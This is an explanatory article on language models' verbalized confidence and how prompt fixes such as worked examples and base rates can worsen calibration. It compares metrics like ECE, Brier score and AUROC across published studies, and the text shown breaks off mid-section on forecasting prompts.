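# When prompting fixes for language model overconfidence make it worse

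## What is a model's stated confidence, and what counts as making it worse?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and they answer fluently whether they are right or wrong, so readers can't easily tell which answers to trust. A user can ask for the probability that an answer is correct, and the model will write back a percentage, a decimal or a phrase like "highly likely". Researchers call this verbalized confidence, and it is usually too high. If it were reliable, software could use it to send doubtful answers to a person or a stronger model and let the rest through.

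Retraining a model is expensive, and most users cannot do it, so people try to use the prompt to correct the model's stated confidence. They show it solved examples with sensible confidence scores, tell it how often similar answers are right, instruct it to be cautious, or ask for reasons why the answer might be wrong. Some of these fixes help, but others make the stated confidence worse, occasionally while improving one popular measure of it, so it matters what "worse" means.

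### How the number is obtained

A typical prompt comes from Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. It tells the model to reason through a true-or-false statement, give its best answer and add a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for the probability that the answer is correct. The number should be "an honest reflection of how likely you believe it is". Their illustration uses the statement that the Sahara is the largest desert in the world. The reply is a short structured record with a line of reasoning, the answer "False" and the confidence 0.85. (The answer is right, since Antarctica counts as a larger desert.)

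There are many ways to ask a model for its confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the same researchers ask for a probability on every option and use the one for the option the model chose. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and remind the model that 25 means a random guess among four options. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its own finished answer before asking for a score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) replaces numbers with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tried 17 prompts on 11 models and ten datasets, and found that the reliability of the scores depended strongly on how they asked.

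Verbalized confidence is easy to confuse with two other signals. One is token probability. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a researcher with access to the computation can read off the probability of the tokens that make up the answer. For a multiple-choice question this may be a single number, the probability of the letter C. For an answer of $m$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ to a question $x$, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean:

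$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p(t_i\mid x,t_{<i})\right)$$

Confidence can be read from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A hybrid method called P(True) shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". In neither method does the model write the number down. Token probabilities can be high for a false claim if each word follows naturally from the ones before it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Michael and colleagues ran into another problem. Once a model has written out its reasoning and concluded that the answer is C, the probability of the letter C carries little independent information.

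The other signal is agreement among repeated samples, or self-consistency. The researcher asks the model the same question $n$ times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven replies out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it requires $n$ runs, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a confidence of 1.

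No confidence signal has proved best in every comparison. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that verbalized confidence from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often halving the calibration error. Other comparisons favored token probabilities, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal does better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers are the same. On 50 hard science questions put to GPT-4.1 mini, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to rank them. Because the signals can diverge, a prompt fix that changes the written number does not necessarily change either of the others.

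### Measuring it

Take $n$ questions. Let $p_i$ be the confidence the model states for its answer to question $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest measure is the confidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)$$

The gap is a model's average stated confidence minus its accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. It is easy to read, and it is the only one of the usual measures that shows the direction of the error. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model can be far too sure of some answers and far too unsure of others and still have a gap of zero.

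Expected calibration error, or ECE, removes some of that cancellation. Calibration means agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence: of all the answers marked 80%, 80% should be right. To compute ECE, the researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence $\bar p_b$ and accuracy $\bar y_b$ in each bin $B_b$, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by its size:

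$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\bigr|$$

ECE depends on the bins used to calculate it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins, Yang and colleagues use twenty, and Michael and colleagues use ten plus an extra one for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean very little.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

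$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$. The expected score is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, so the expected score is lowest when the model states exactly $q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. This is a useful minimum standard for competence, and five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did worse.

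Then there is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\Pr(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

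An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so subtracting 20 points from every score doesn't change it. It is often the measure that matters most when using confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Four ways a fix can fail

A hypothetical model gets 70 of 100 questions right, stating 90% confidence in every right answer and 73% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one; real models never separate the two so cleanly. Mean confidence is 84.9%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is about +15 points. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.73², or 0.167. ECE is 0.289, nearly twice the gap, because the model is underconfident on the right answers, and this offsets part of its overconfidence on the wrong ones in the gap but not in ECE.

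Suppose a line added to the prompt makes the model state 70% for every answer. The gap and ECE both fall to zero, so the fix is a complete success by the two most popular measures. But this flattening also raises the Brier score from 0.167 to 0.21 and lowers AUROC to 0.5, because a reader can no longer use the stated confidence to tell a good answer from a bad one. Yang and colleagues and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn in general terms that a constant score equal to overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular answer. Subtracting 15 points from every original number, leaving 75% and 58%, would also close the gap, but it would keep the ordering and lower the Brier score to 0.145.

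Flattening also happens in practice. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE was a near-ideal 0.064, entirely because the model was good at arithmetic.

In a reversal, a correction that should lower confidence raises it. Suppose the model in the example now states 95% confidence in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones. The gap grows to +22 points and the Brier score rises to 0.219. ECE barely changes, from 0.289 to 0.290, because the higher confidence adds almost exactly as much error on the wrong answers as it removes on the right ones.

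The opposite problem is overshoot, where the fix lowers confidence as intended but by too much. If it removes 30 points from every number, the model writes 60% and 43%, and the gap changes from +15 to −15. The Brier score stays at 0.167. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the model is used. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence in most deployments, which is reasonable where a doubtful answer leads only to a quick human check, but less so where every check is expensive.

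Finally, a fix can make the answers worse without changing the stated confidence. Long instructions or awkward examples might turn ten right answers into wrong ones, each still marked 90%. Mean confidence stays at 84.9% while accuracy is now 60%, so the gap is +25 points. The Brier score rises to 0.247, and AUROC falls to 0.875. ECE improves from 0.289 to 0.249 even though the answers got worse, because the answers marked 90% used to be right every time and are now right 86% of the time, which is closer to the stated 90%.

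| Outcome | Stated when right / wrong | Accuracy | Gap (points) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 90% / 73% | 70% | +15 | 0.289 | 0.167 | 1.0 |
| Flattening | 70% / 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| Reversal | 95% / 85% | 70% | +22 | 0.290 | 0.219 | 1.0 |
| Overshoot | 60% / 43% | 70% | −15 | 0.409 | 0.167 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy falls | 90% / 73%, ten new errors at 90% | 60% | +25 | 0.249 | 0.247 | 0.875 |
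| Even cut of 15 points | 75% / 58% | 70% | 0 | 0.349 | 0.145 | 1.0 |

The example is deliberately extreme, and ECE is more reliable when each bin contains both right and wrong answers, as it normally does. Still, every measure in the table misses at least one of the failures. If a study reports only the gap or only ECE, a prompt that makes stated confidence worse can appear to improve it, and several of the experiments on prompt fixes report only one of the two.

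### Where models start

The broadest recent picture of stated confidence before any fix comes from Michael and colleagues, whose preregistered study covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a gap of nine points. That headline depends on the mix of questions, however. Averaging the paper's per-model figures with equal weight for each set gives about 80% stated against 73% right, and the sets differ widely:

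| Question set | Task | Stated | Right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school test | 84% | 59% | +25 |

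Every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident on the two easiest sets. The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got at least 95% right, and o3 was underconfident, with a stated confidence of 82%. The other seven were overconfident, getting between 29% and 45% right while stating between 64% and 90% confidence.

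Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, meaning overconfidence on hard questions together with underconfidence on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. Comparing question sets is a weak test of it, because logic puzzles differ from reading passages in much more than difficulty. So Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model must guess how old the person will be when they die and estimate how likely that guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a 25-year-old man, 78 is a good guess at any of those margins, but its chance of landing within one year is small, which is obvious from the question.

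Nobody has to wait for anyone to die. US life tables supply the true probability that a guess $k$, with margin $r$, covers the age at death of a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$:

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance of surviving to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. The researchers could therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, which they could not get by marking a single answer right or wrong.

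With a margin of one year, the hardest version, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while their true chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the easiest version, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points between the two versions, a little over half of the 82-point rise in the chance of success.

Michael and colleagues explain this by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty acts directly on whether an answer is right. It acts on confidence only through the model's blurred reading of how hard the question is. A forecaster with a blurred reading stays closer to the middle of the scale than the facts do, and so comes out too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. No vanity is necessary, and this is one reason the finding matters for the older debate about people, where some psychologists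 blame overconfidence on the wish to think well of oneself. (It doesn't settle that debate. Models learn from human writing and from human approval, and could have picked up a confident manner from either.)

Noise cannot fully explain overconfidence, because on a balanced test it would produce errors that roughly cancel. The researchers say that part of the overconfidence arises simply because the questions are hard enough. For the rest, they point to unknown unknowns, where a model may lack a relevant fact and have no sign that it is missing.

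The hard-easy effect varies widely between models. The study fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty on LifeEval. A slope of 0 means that confidence fully tracks difficulty, and a slope near 1 means that confidence barely changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, stating about 80% on average almost regardless of the margin. GPT-4o had a slope of 0.604. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.168. Some of that advantage probably comes from memorization, since the life tables are public and an automated check found clear use of specific table values in more than 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no sign of memorization and still had slopes of 0.180 and 0.327. The hard-easy effect also remained when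 the researchers kept only the replies with no evidence of memorized values.

Other studies also find that models' stated confidence varies less than their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models algorithmically generated reasoning problems, to prevent them from answering from memory. The models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 points (o1) and 60 points (GPT-3.5), and their stated confidence was very similar even though their accuracy differed. Within both GPT-4o and o1, when confidence fell by ten points, accuracy fell by about 25. People who answered a sample of the same problems got 66% right and estimated their accuracy at 70%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the very hardest tasks, but that their difficulty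 ratings for the other tasks barely tracked their success rate.

When Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 in 2023, the stated scores clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five, much as people express certainty. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 had the best average AUROC, at only 0.627. Small models can still do this badly or worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a model that runs on users' own devices and found a mean confidence of 98.8% on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than chance. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, under a minimal prompt, models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that such scores fail as measurements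 even before calibration is considered, because they have already lost the order between answers. These models give nearly the same score to every answer before anyone tries to fix them, so a prompt that lowers all their scores together can shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy without making the scores any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Larger and newer models vary their stated confidence more, and some no longer lean towards overconfidence. In ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question and had a Brier score of 0.103, level with the human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model, had a Brier score of 0.367, with an accuracy of 55% and an ECE of 0.344. Confident errors also persist in harder settings. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models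 from six labs, 120 of the 167 wrong answers (72%) in the "buried" test arm had a stated confidence above 80, though a provisional rescoring of disputed answers lowered that share to about half.

Claude Opus 4.6 also appears on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the best models. It answered 34% correctly, with a calibration error of 46 points. The leaderboard calculates this error as a root mean square over bins, which weights large misses more heavily than ECE does. With accuracy that low, an error that large has to be mostly overconfidence. So the same model was underconfident on one test and very overconfident on another, though the settings may have differed.

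That makes it hard to choose the direction of a correction in advance. An instruction that lowered every stated confidence by nine points would cancel the average gap that Michael and colleagues found across their question sets. On LifeEval, it would leave the one-year guesses badly overconfident, at 25% against a true 9.6%, and lower the 20-year guesses, which were already too low, to 71.5% against a true 92%.

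## Do worked examples in the prompt improve stated confidence?

A fixed correction, such as taking nine points off every confidence score, sets the direction of the adjustment before anyone has seen the questions. Worked examples show the model some questions, answers and confidence scores, and leave it to judge the next question in the same way, without setting a direction in advance. Researchers call these examples exemplars. They call a prompt with a few exemplars "few-shot" and a prompt with none "zero-shot".

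Worked examples sometimes help, but in one recent experiment they slightly improved three models' stated confidence on arithmetic and worsened it on trivia. Part of the difficulty is that a model can simply reuse the confidence score in an example instead of learning from it how to state its own confidence.

### What an exemplar teaches, and what leaks

A model can most easily learn the format from a worked example, including where to put the score and whether to write it as a percentage or a decimal. Several examples with different scores also show how much of the scale to use, which should help models that write 95% or 100% almost every time. If the low scores go with doubtful answers, the model can also learn when to give a low score.

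Here is an invented prompt in which both exemplars carry the same score:

> Answer the question, then give the probability that your answer is right.
>
> Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? Answer: Mercury. Confidence: 90%
>
> Question: Who wrote *Middlemarch*? Answer: George Eliot. Confidence: 90%
>
> Question: Which river runs through Baghdad?

A model that imitates this prompt closely will write 90% again, however likely its answer about Baghdad is to be right. It can also follow the average of the example scores, so that after 85%, 90% and 95% it settles near 90% without copying any one score. Both answers above are also right, which suggests that answers in this setting usually are.

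In the next version the scores differ:

> Answer the question, then give the probability that your answer is right.
>
> Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? Answer: Mercury. Confidence: 98%
>
> Question: In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas? Answer: 1506. Confidence: 35%
>
> Question: Which river runs through Baghdad?

The treaty dates from 1494, so the low score is attached to a wrong answer, and the prompt now contains some information about when to be unsure. But the two scores average about 66%, and half the answers are wrong. The model can still carry these figures over to the questions that follow, where neither may apply.

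A deeper problem with writing scores by hand is that the right score for an exemplar is the model's own chance of answering that question correctly, which the person writing the prompt rarely knows. For a model that reliably gets the treaty's date right, the second exemplar demonstrates a score that is too low. Two or three exemplars also can't demonstrate calibration, since it takes many answers marked 70% to show that 70% of them are right.

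### Better on arithmetic, worse on trivia

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tried three exemplars with the open models Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and took the exemplars from the training portion of each set.

Their design has a useful feature. They ask for the confidence before the model answers, in a separate prompt, and they measure the model's ability on each question by sampling 100 answers and counting how many are right. The exemplars can therefore change the stated confidence but not the answers it is scored against. If $s_i$ is the stated confidence on question $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the share of the 100 answers that are right, the score is

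$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\mu_i)^2$$

This is a Brier score with the chance variation from scoring a single answer removed. A perfect forecaster would score zero, so the figures are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | No exemplars | Three exemplars | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 49% | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.2745 |
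| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.2865 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 65% | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.2639 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 93% | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.3119 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 94% | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.3144 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 96% | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.3195 |

On TriviaQA, the worked examples made the score worse for all three models. The change for gpt-oss-20b is too small to mean much, especially as the paper gives no margin of error for this comparison, but Qwen3-8B's score got about 11% worse. Olmo's score went from barely better than random numbers between 0 and 1 would get to slightly worse. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, Olmo and Qwen would each have scored about 0.19 by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, which is better than either scored with or without the examples.

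On GSM8K, all three models improved by between 4% and 6%, but there was very little error to correct. Without exemplars, ECE was between 0.012 and 0.018 on GSM8K, compared with 0.169 to 0.322 on TriviaQA. So the exemplars helped a little where stated confidence was already well calibrated and did harm where it was poorly calibrated.

The exemplars may have raised the models' stated confidence, which would explain both results. Higher confidence would be closer to their accuracy on arithmetic, where they are nearly always right, and further from it on trivia, where they are often wrong. This is a guess, because the paper does not give the scores attached to the exemplars, and a Brier score does not show whether confidence rose or fell.

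### Large models and small ones in 2024

Model size might also matter. Yang, Tsai and Yamada's 2024 benchmark included one prompt with a single example and another with five. The examples clearly made confidence scores less reliable in models with seven or eight billion parameters (Gemma 1.1, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5). The best change for these models was a simple rewording, which asked for the probability that the answer is correct instead of a "confidence score". In the larger models, from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 to GPT-4o, examples improved reliability more than the simple rewordings did.

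The 2026 results on TriviaQA fit this pattern, since Olmo and Qwen3-8B are small models, but the gains on GSM8K do not. The 2024 dividing line between small and large models is also out of date. A small model from 2026 can do things that a much larger one could not do in 2024, and the leading models of December 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o.

The five exemplars themselves are worth a closer look, because they show how much a handful of scores can carry:

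| Question in the exemplar | Answer given | Right? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's largest silk producer | "Environment of Italy" | Yes, if oddly put | 89% |
| The value of the 5 in 145,826 | 5 thousands | Yes | 77% |
| What a fox was looking for in the forest | Pretty flowers | No | 47% |
| Moral arguments for corporate responsibility | A wrong set of terms | No | 24% |
| Why the Moon has no weather | The lack of magnetic poles | No | 8% |

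The researchers chose scores that cover most of the scale to avoid favoring any part of it. The right answers have higher scores than the wrong ones, so the examples do show when to be unsure. But the scores average 49%, while average accuracy on the benchmark's datasets ranged from about 50% to 90%. If an overconfident model moved its stated confidence toward the examples' average, that would lower its confidence and could reduce ECE even if the model had learned nothing about which answers to doubt.

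Some evidence suggests that the large models learned more than this. The best prompt for them combined the five exemplars with the request for a probability and a longer description of what to consider when choosing it. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 7 points, and GPT-4o's scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. Since the prompt changed several things at once, the whole improvement can't be attributed to the exemplars.

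This benchmark also provides direct evidence of copying. Gemma 1.1 with two billion parameters repeated scores from the exemplars so often that most of its replies to those prompts were useless. The exemplars' unusual scores make copying easier to detect, because models otherwise mostly write multiples of five. A reply of 47% to a prompt containing 47% is therefore probably a copy. Yang, Tsai and Yamada removed every reply whose score matched an exemplar, for all models, and left the smallest Gemma out of their main analysis.

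That filter is reasonable for research, but it means the results measure the prompt and the filter together. A user who pastes in the same five exemplars also gets the copies that the filter would remove. The filter also can't catch a model that writes 50% because it saw 47% in an exemplar.

### Which scores to show

If the confidence scores in worked examples influence the scores a model states, the choice of example scores matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, searched for the best scores to include. The paper covers 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but the search used only three small ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Qwen2.5 7B) on three tasks. Confidence ranged from 0 to 10.

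In the search, the researchers gave base models, which have learned only to continue text, two examples and tried different pairs of scores on them. They gave instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, a single example score. For each setting, they recorded accuracy and the correlation between the written score and the model's token probability for its answer.

Two scores that were close but not identical worked best. When both exemplars carried the same score, the models' own scores bunched together and the correlation fell. The prompt with two 90s could likewise teach the model to state the same confidence every time. A very high exemplar score also caused bunching, with most replies between 8 and 10. Considering both accuracy and correlation, the researchers chose 5 and 6 for one base-model prompt, 4 and 5 for the other, and a single 2 for the instruction-tuned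 models.

One of the tasks asks for a humorous misspelling of a film or band name, and the exemplars give "the gins of navarone" a confidence of 5 and "toe avengers" a 6, although both answers are correct. Taken literally, these scores teach the model to be about 55% sure of correct answers. The exemplars seem to work because they leave the model room to state higher or lower confidence, not because their scores are accurate.

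The models often gave scores well above those of the exemplars. In the baseline of another experiment in the same paper, on praise and criticism in prompts, three base models averaged 8.4 out of 10, although the exemplar scores in the selected base-model prompts lay between 4 and 6. Instruction-tuned models often gave high scores too, despite an exemplar score of 2. A high exemplar score therefore seems to reinforce the models' existing tendency to score high, pushing nearly all their scores towards the top, while a middling one has less effect because it runs against that tendency. That would make two exemplars at 90% riskier than two at 50%, though the paper did not test how the two cases compare in calibration.

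The search measured whether the written score rose and fell with the token probability, not whether the score was calibrated, and token probability is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Token probabilities from the instruction-tuned models had an average ECE of about 0.29 across the paper's eight classification tasks, and the written scores were just as bad. A prompt that makes the two agree could therefore make the written score repeat the token probability's error.

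Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that more varied confidence scores correlated better with token probabilities but were also further from them in value. If the same pattern holds for correctness, an exemplar that stops a model from giving almost all 9s and 10s may improve AUROC, which depends on the order of the scores, while worsening ECE, which depends on their values. Anyone using the scores to choose which answers to check might accept that trade, but it would be a bad one for a system that acts on every answer with a score above 80%.

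Exemplars may not need meaningful scores for a model's stated confidence to reflect some of its uncertainty, at least on trivia. In the paper's tests on free-form questions, the exemplars carried random scores from 0 to 10, and one perfectly clear answer about the 1980s got a 0. On TriviaQA, all ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models still tended to state higher confidence when their repeated answers agreed, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.59. On CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, the correlations were mostly near zero. There was no matching run with sensible scores, so we can't tell how much the random ones affected the results.

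### What older experiments suggest

Language models were copying answers from exemplars long before researchers began attaching confidence scores to them. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four exemplars and asked it to complete simple facts, such as where a person was born. The version with 2.7 billion parameters repeated one of the four exemplar answers in 50.2% of its predictions, although those answers were correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the last exemplar's answer by 16 percentage points and the first one's by about 8. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model called nearly 90% of them negative after seeing three positive exemplars followed by one negative.

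(The word "calibrate" in that title means something else. The researchers were correcting a lean toward certain answers, much as one zeroes a set of scales, and the goal was better accuracy rather than honest confidence.)

A confidence score is also text the model generates, so the same biases could affect it. A model might give higher scores when the last example in the prompt has a score of 95% than when the same examples appear in another order. However, the examples in the 2021 experiment had no confidence scores to copy, and GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, as current chatbots are.

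Another older experiment looked at confidence itself, but read it from token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, a separate team despite the matching surnames, tested LLaMA models with between zero and eight exemplars. Going from none to one raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B on all eight datasets they report in detail, and raised its calibration error on six of them:

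| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, none → one | ECE, none → one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film review sentiment | 61% → 93% | 0.083 → 0.163 |
| CB | Whether a text supports a claim | 50% → 70% | 0.069 → 0.312 |
| OpenBook QA | Elementary science | 39% → 56% | 0.036 → 0.231 |
| AGNews | News topics | 37% → 83% | 0.261 → 0.043 |
| Strategy QA | Multi-step yes-or-no questions | 45% → 62% | 0.204 → 0.154 |

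The figures don't quite show that exemplars cause overconfidence. With one exemplar, LLaMA-30B got only 7% of the film reviews wrong, yet its ECE was 0.163. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of that, because confidence cannot go above 100%, and the rest has to be underconfidence. One exemplar made the model much better at the task, but its confidence was still too low for its new accuracy.

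Adding more exemplars reversed some of the harm to calibration. With eight, ECE fell back to 0.080 on the film reviews but was still 0.181 on CB. Varying the exemplars also helped. With eight different film reviews, the smaller LLaMA-7B had 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064. When the researchers repeated one exemplar instead, it had 82% and 0.111, or 61% and 0.219, depending on how they repeated it. This resembles the later finding about identical scores, but the cause may be different because here the whole example was the same.

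These findings need not all apply to verbalized confidence. The 2023 exemplars showed answers without scores, so they could affect confidence only by changing how the model spread its probability over possible answers. A model that writes "Confidence: 80%" is answering a second question, about itself, and exemplars that include scores show it what such answers look like. The token probability could rise while the written number falls. In both cases, though, an exemplar can change accuracy and confidence together, so a rise in ECE may only mean that accuracy has risen faster than confidence.

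### Is it anchoring?

People's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, even when it has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is an obvious possible explanation for why scores in worked examples leak into a model's own estimates. A 90% in the prompt would pull the next estimate toward 90%.

Language models anchor on irrelevant numbers, meaning their answers shift toward them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on managerial decisions with and without an irrelevant number. The models answered by choosing a point on a fixed scale. With the number present, all seven models' average answers moved toward it, by a mean of 16.3% of the scale's length, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale.

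Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring in any of the models. When Kraishan raised the limit on reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from none to an average of 620 tokens, and anchoring persisted. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used well over a thousand regardless of the limit, so the experiment provides little evidence of how longer reasoning would affect those three models. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring by 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The anchoring test used only five scenarios, none of which required a confidence score.

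Anchoring can't fully explain the leak, because some of the evidence looks like copying. An anchored estimate shifts toward 47% but usually doesn't match it, whereas the smallest Gemma repeatedly gave the exemplars' exact numbers. The base models that averaged 8.4 after examples with 5s and 6s could have been anchored if they would have averaged 9 without those examples, but the paper doesn't give that comparison.

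Any movement toward Kraishan's numbers was an error because they were irrelevant by design, but exemplar scores are supposed to be relevant. If a prompt shows five typical questions with scores around 60%, a model that lowers its confidence toward 60% may be drawing a sensible conclusion about how hard the questions are. This counts as learning rather than leakage only if the exemplars really are typical, which the model usually can't check.

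A fairly simple experiment would help to separate these explanations. It would keep the same exemplars but move the 90 from the confidence line to somewhere meaningless, such as a question number. If the stated confidence still rises, the cause is anchoring. If it rises only when the 90 is a confidence score, the model is either copying the score or treating the exemplars as evidence. Changing some of the exemplar answers from right to wrong should show which, because a model that treats exemplars as evidence should become less sure, while one that copies would state the same confidence.

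## What happens when a model is told a base rate or its own record?

Worked examples can give a model some idea of how often answers of a certain kind are right, but only through a handful of cases. Stating the rate in the prompt is more direct. "Base rate" here can mean how often some kind of event happens, such as how often a rocket launches on its planned day, which is relevant to the answer. It can also mean how often the model is right on some kind of question, which is relevant to how far to trust the answer.

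Asking models from 2024 to consider event base rates made little difference to their forecasts. Feedback on a model's own record can lower its stated confidence, but usually does little to help it identify which answers are likely to be wrong. Giving a model a single average, even an accurate one, can worsen its overconfidence on the questions where it was already overconfident.

### Base rates for events

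In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, months after their training data ended. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year and whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier.

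The control prompt asked only for a probability. The other 37 prompts added to it or reworded it. "Base Rate First" asked "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and told the model to adjust from there. It didn't supply the frequency, so the model had to recall or guess it.

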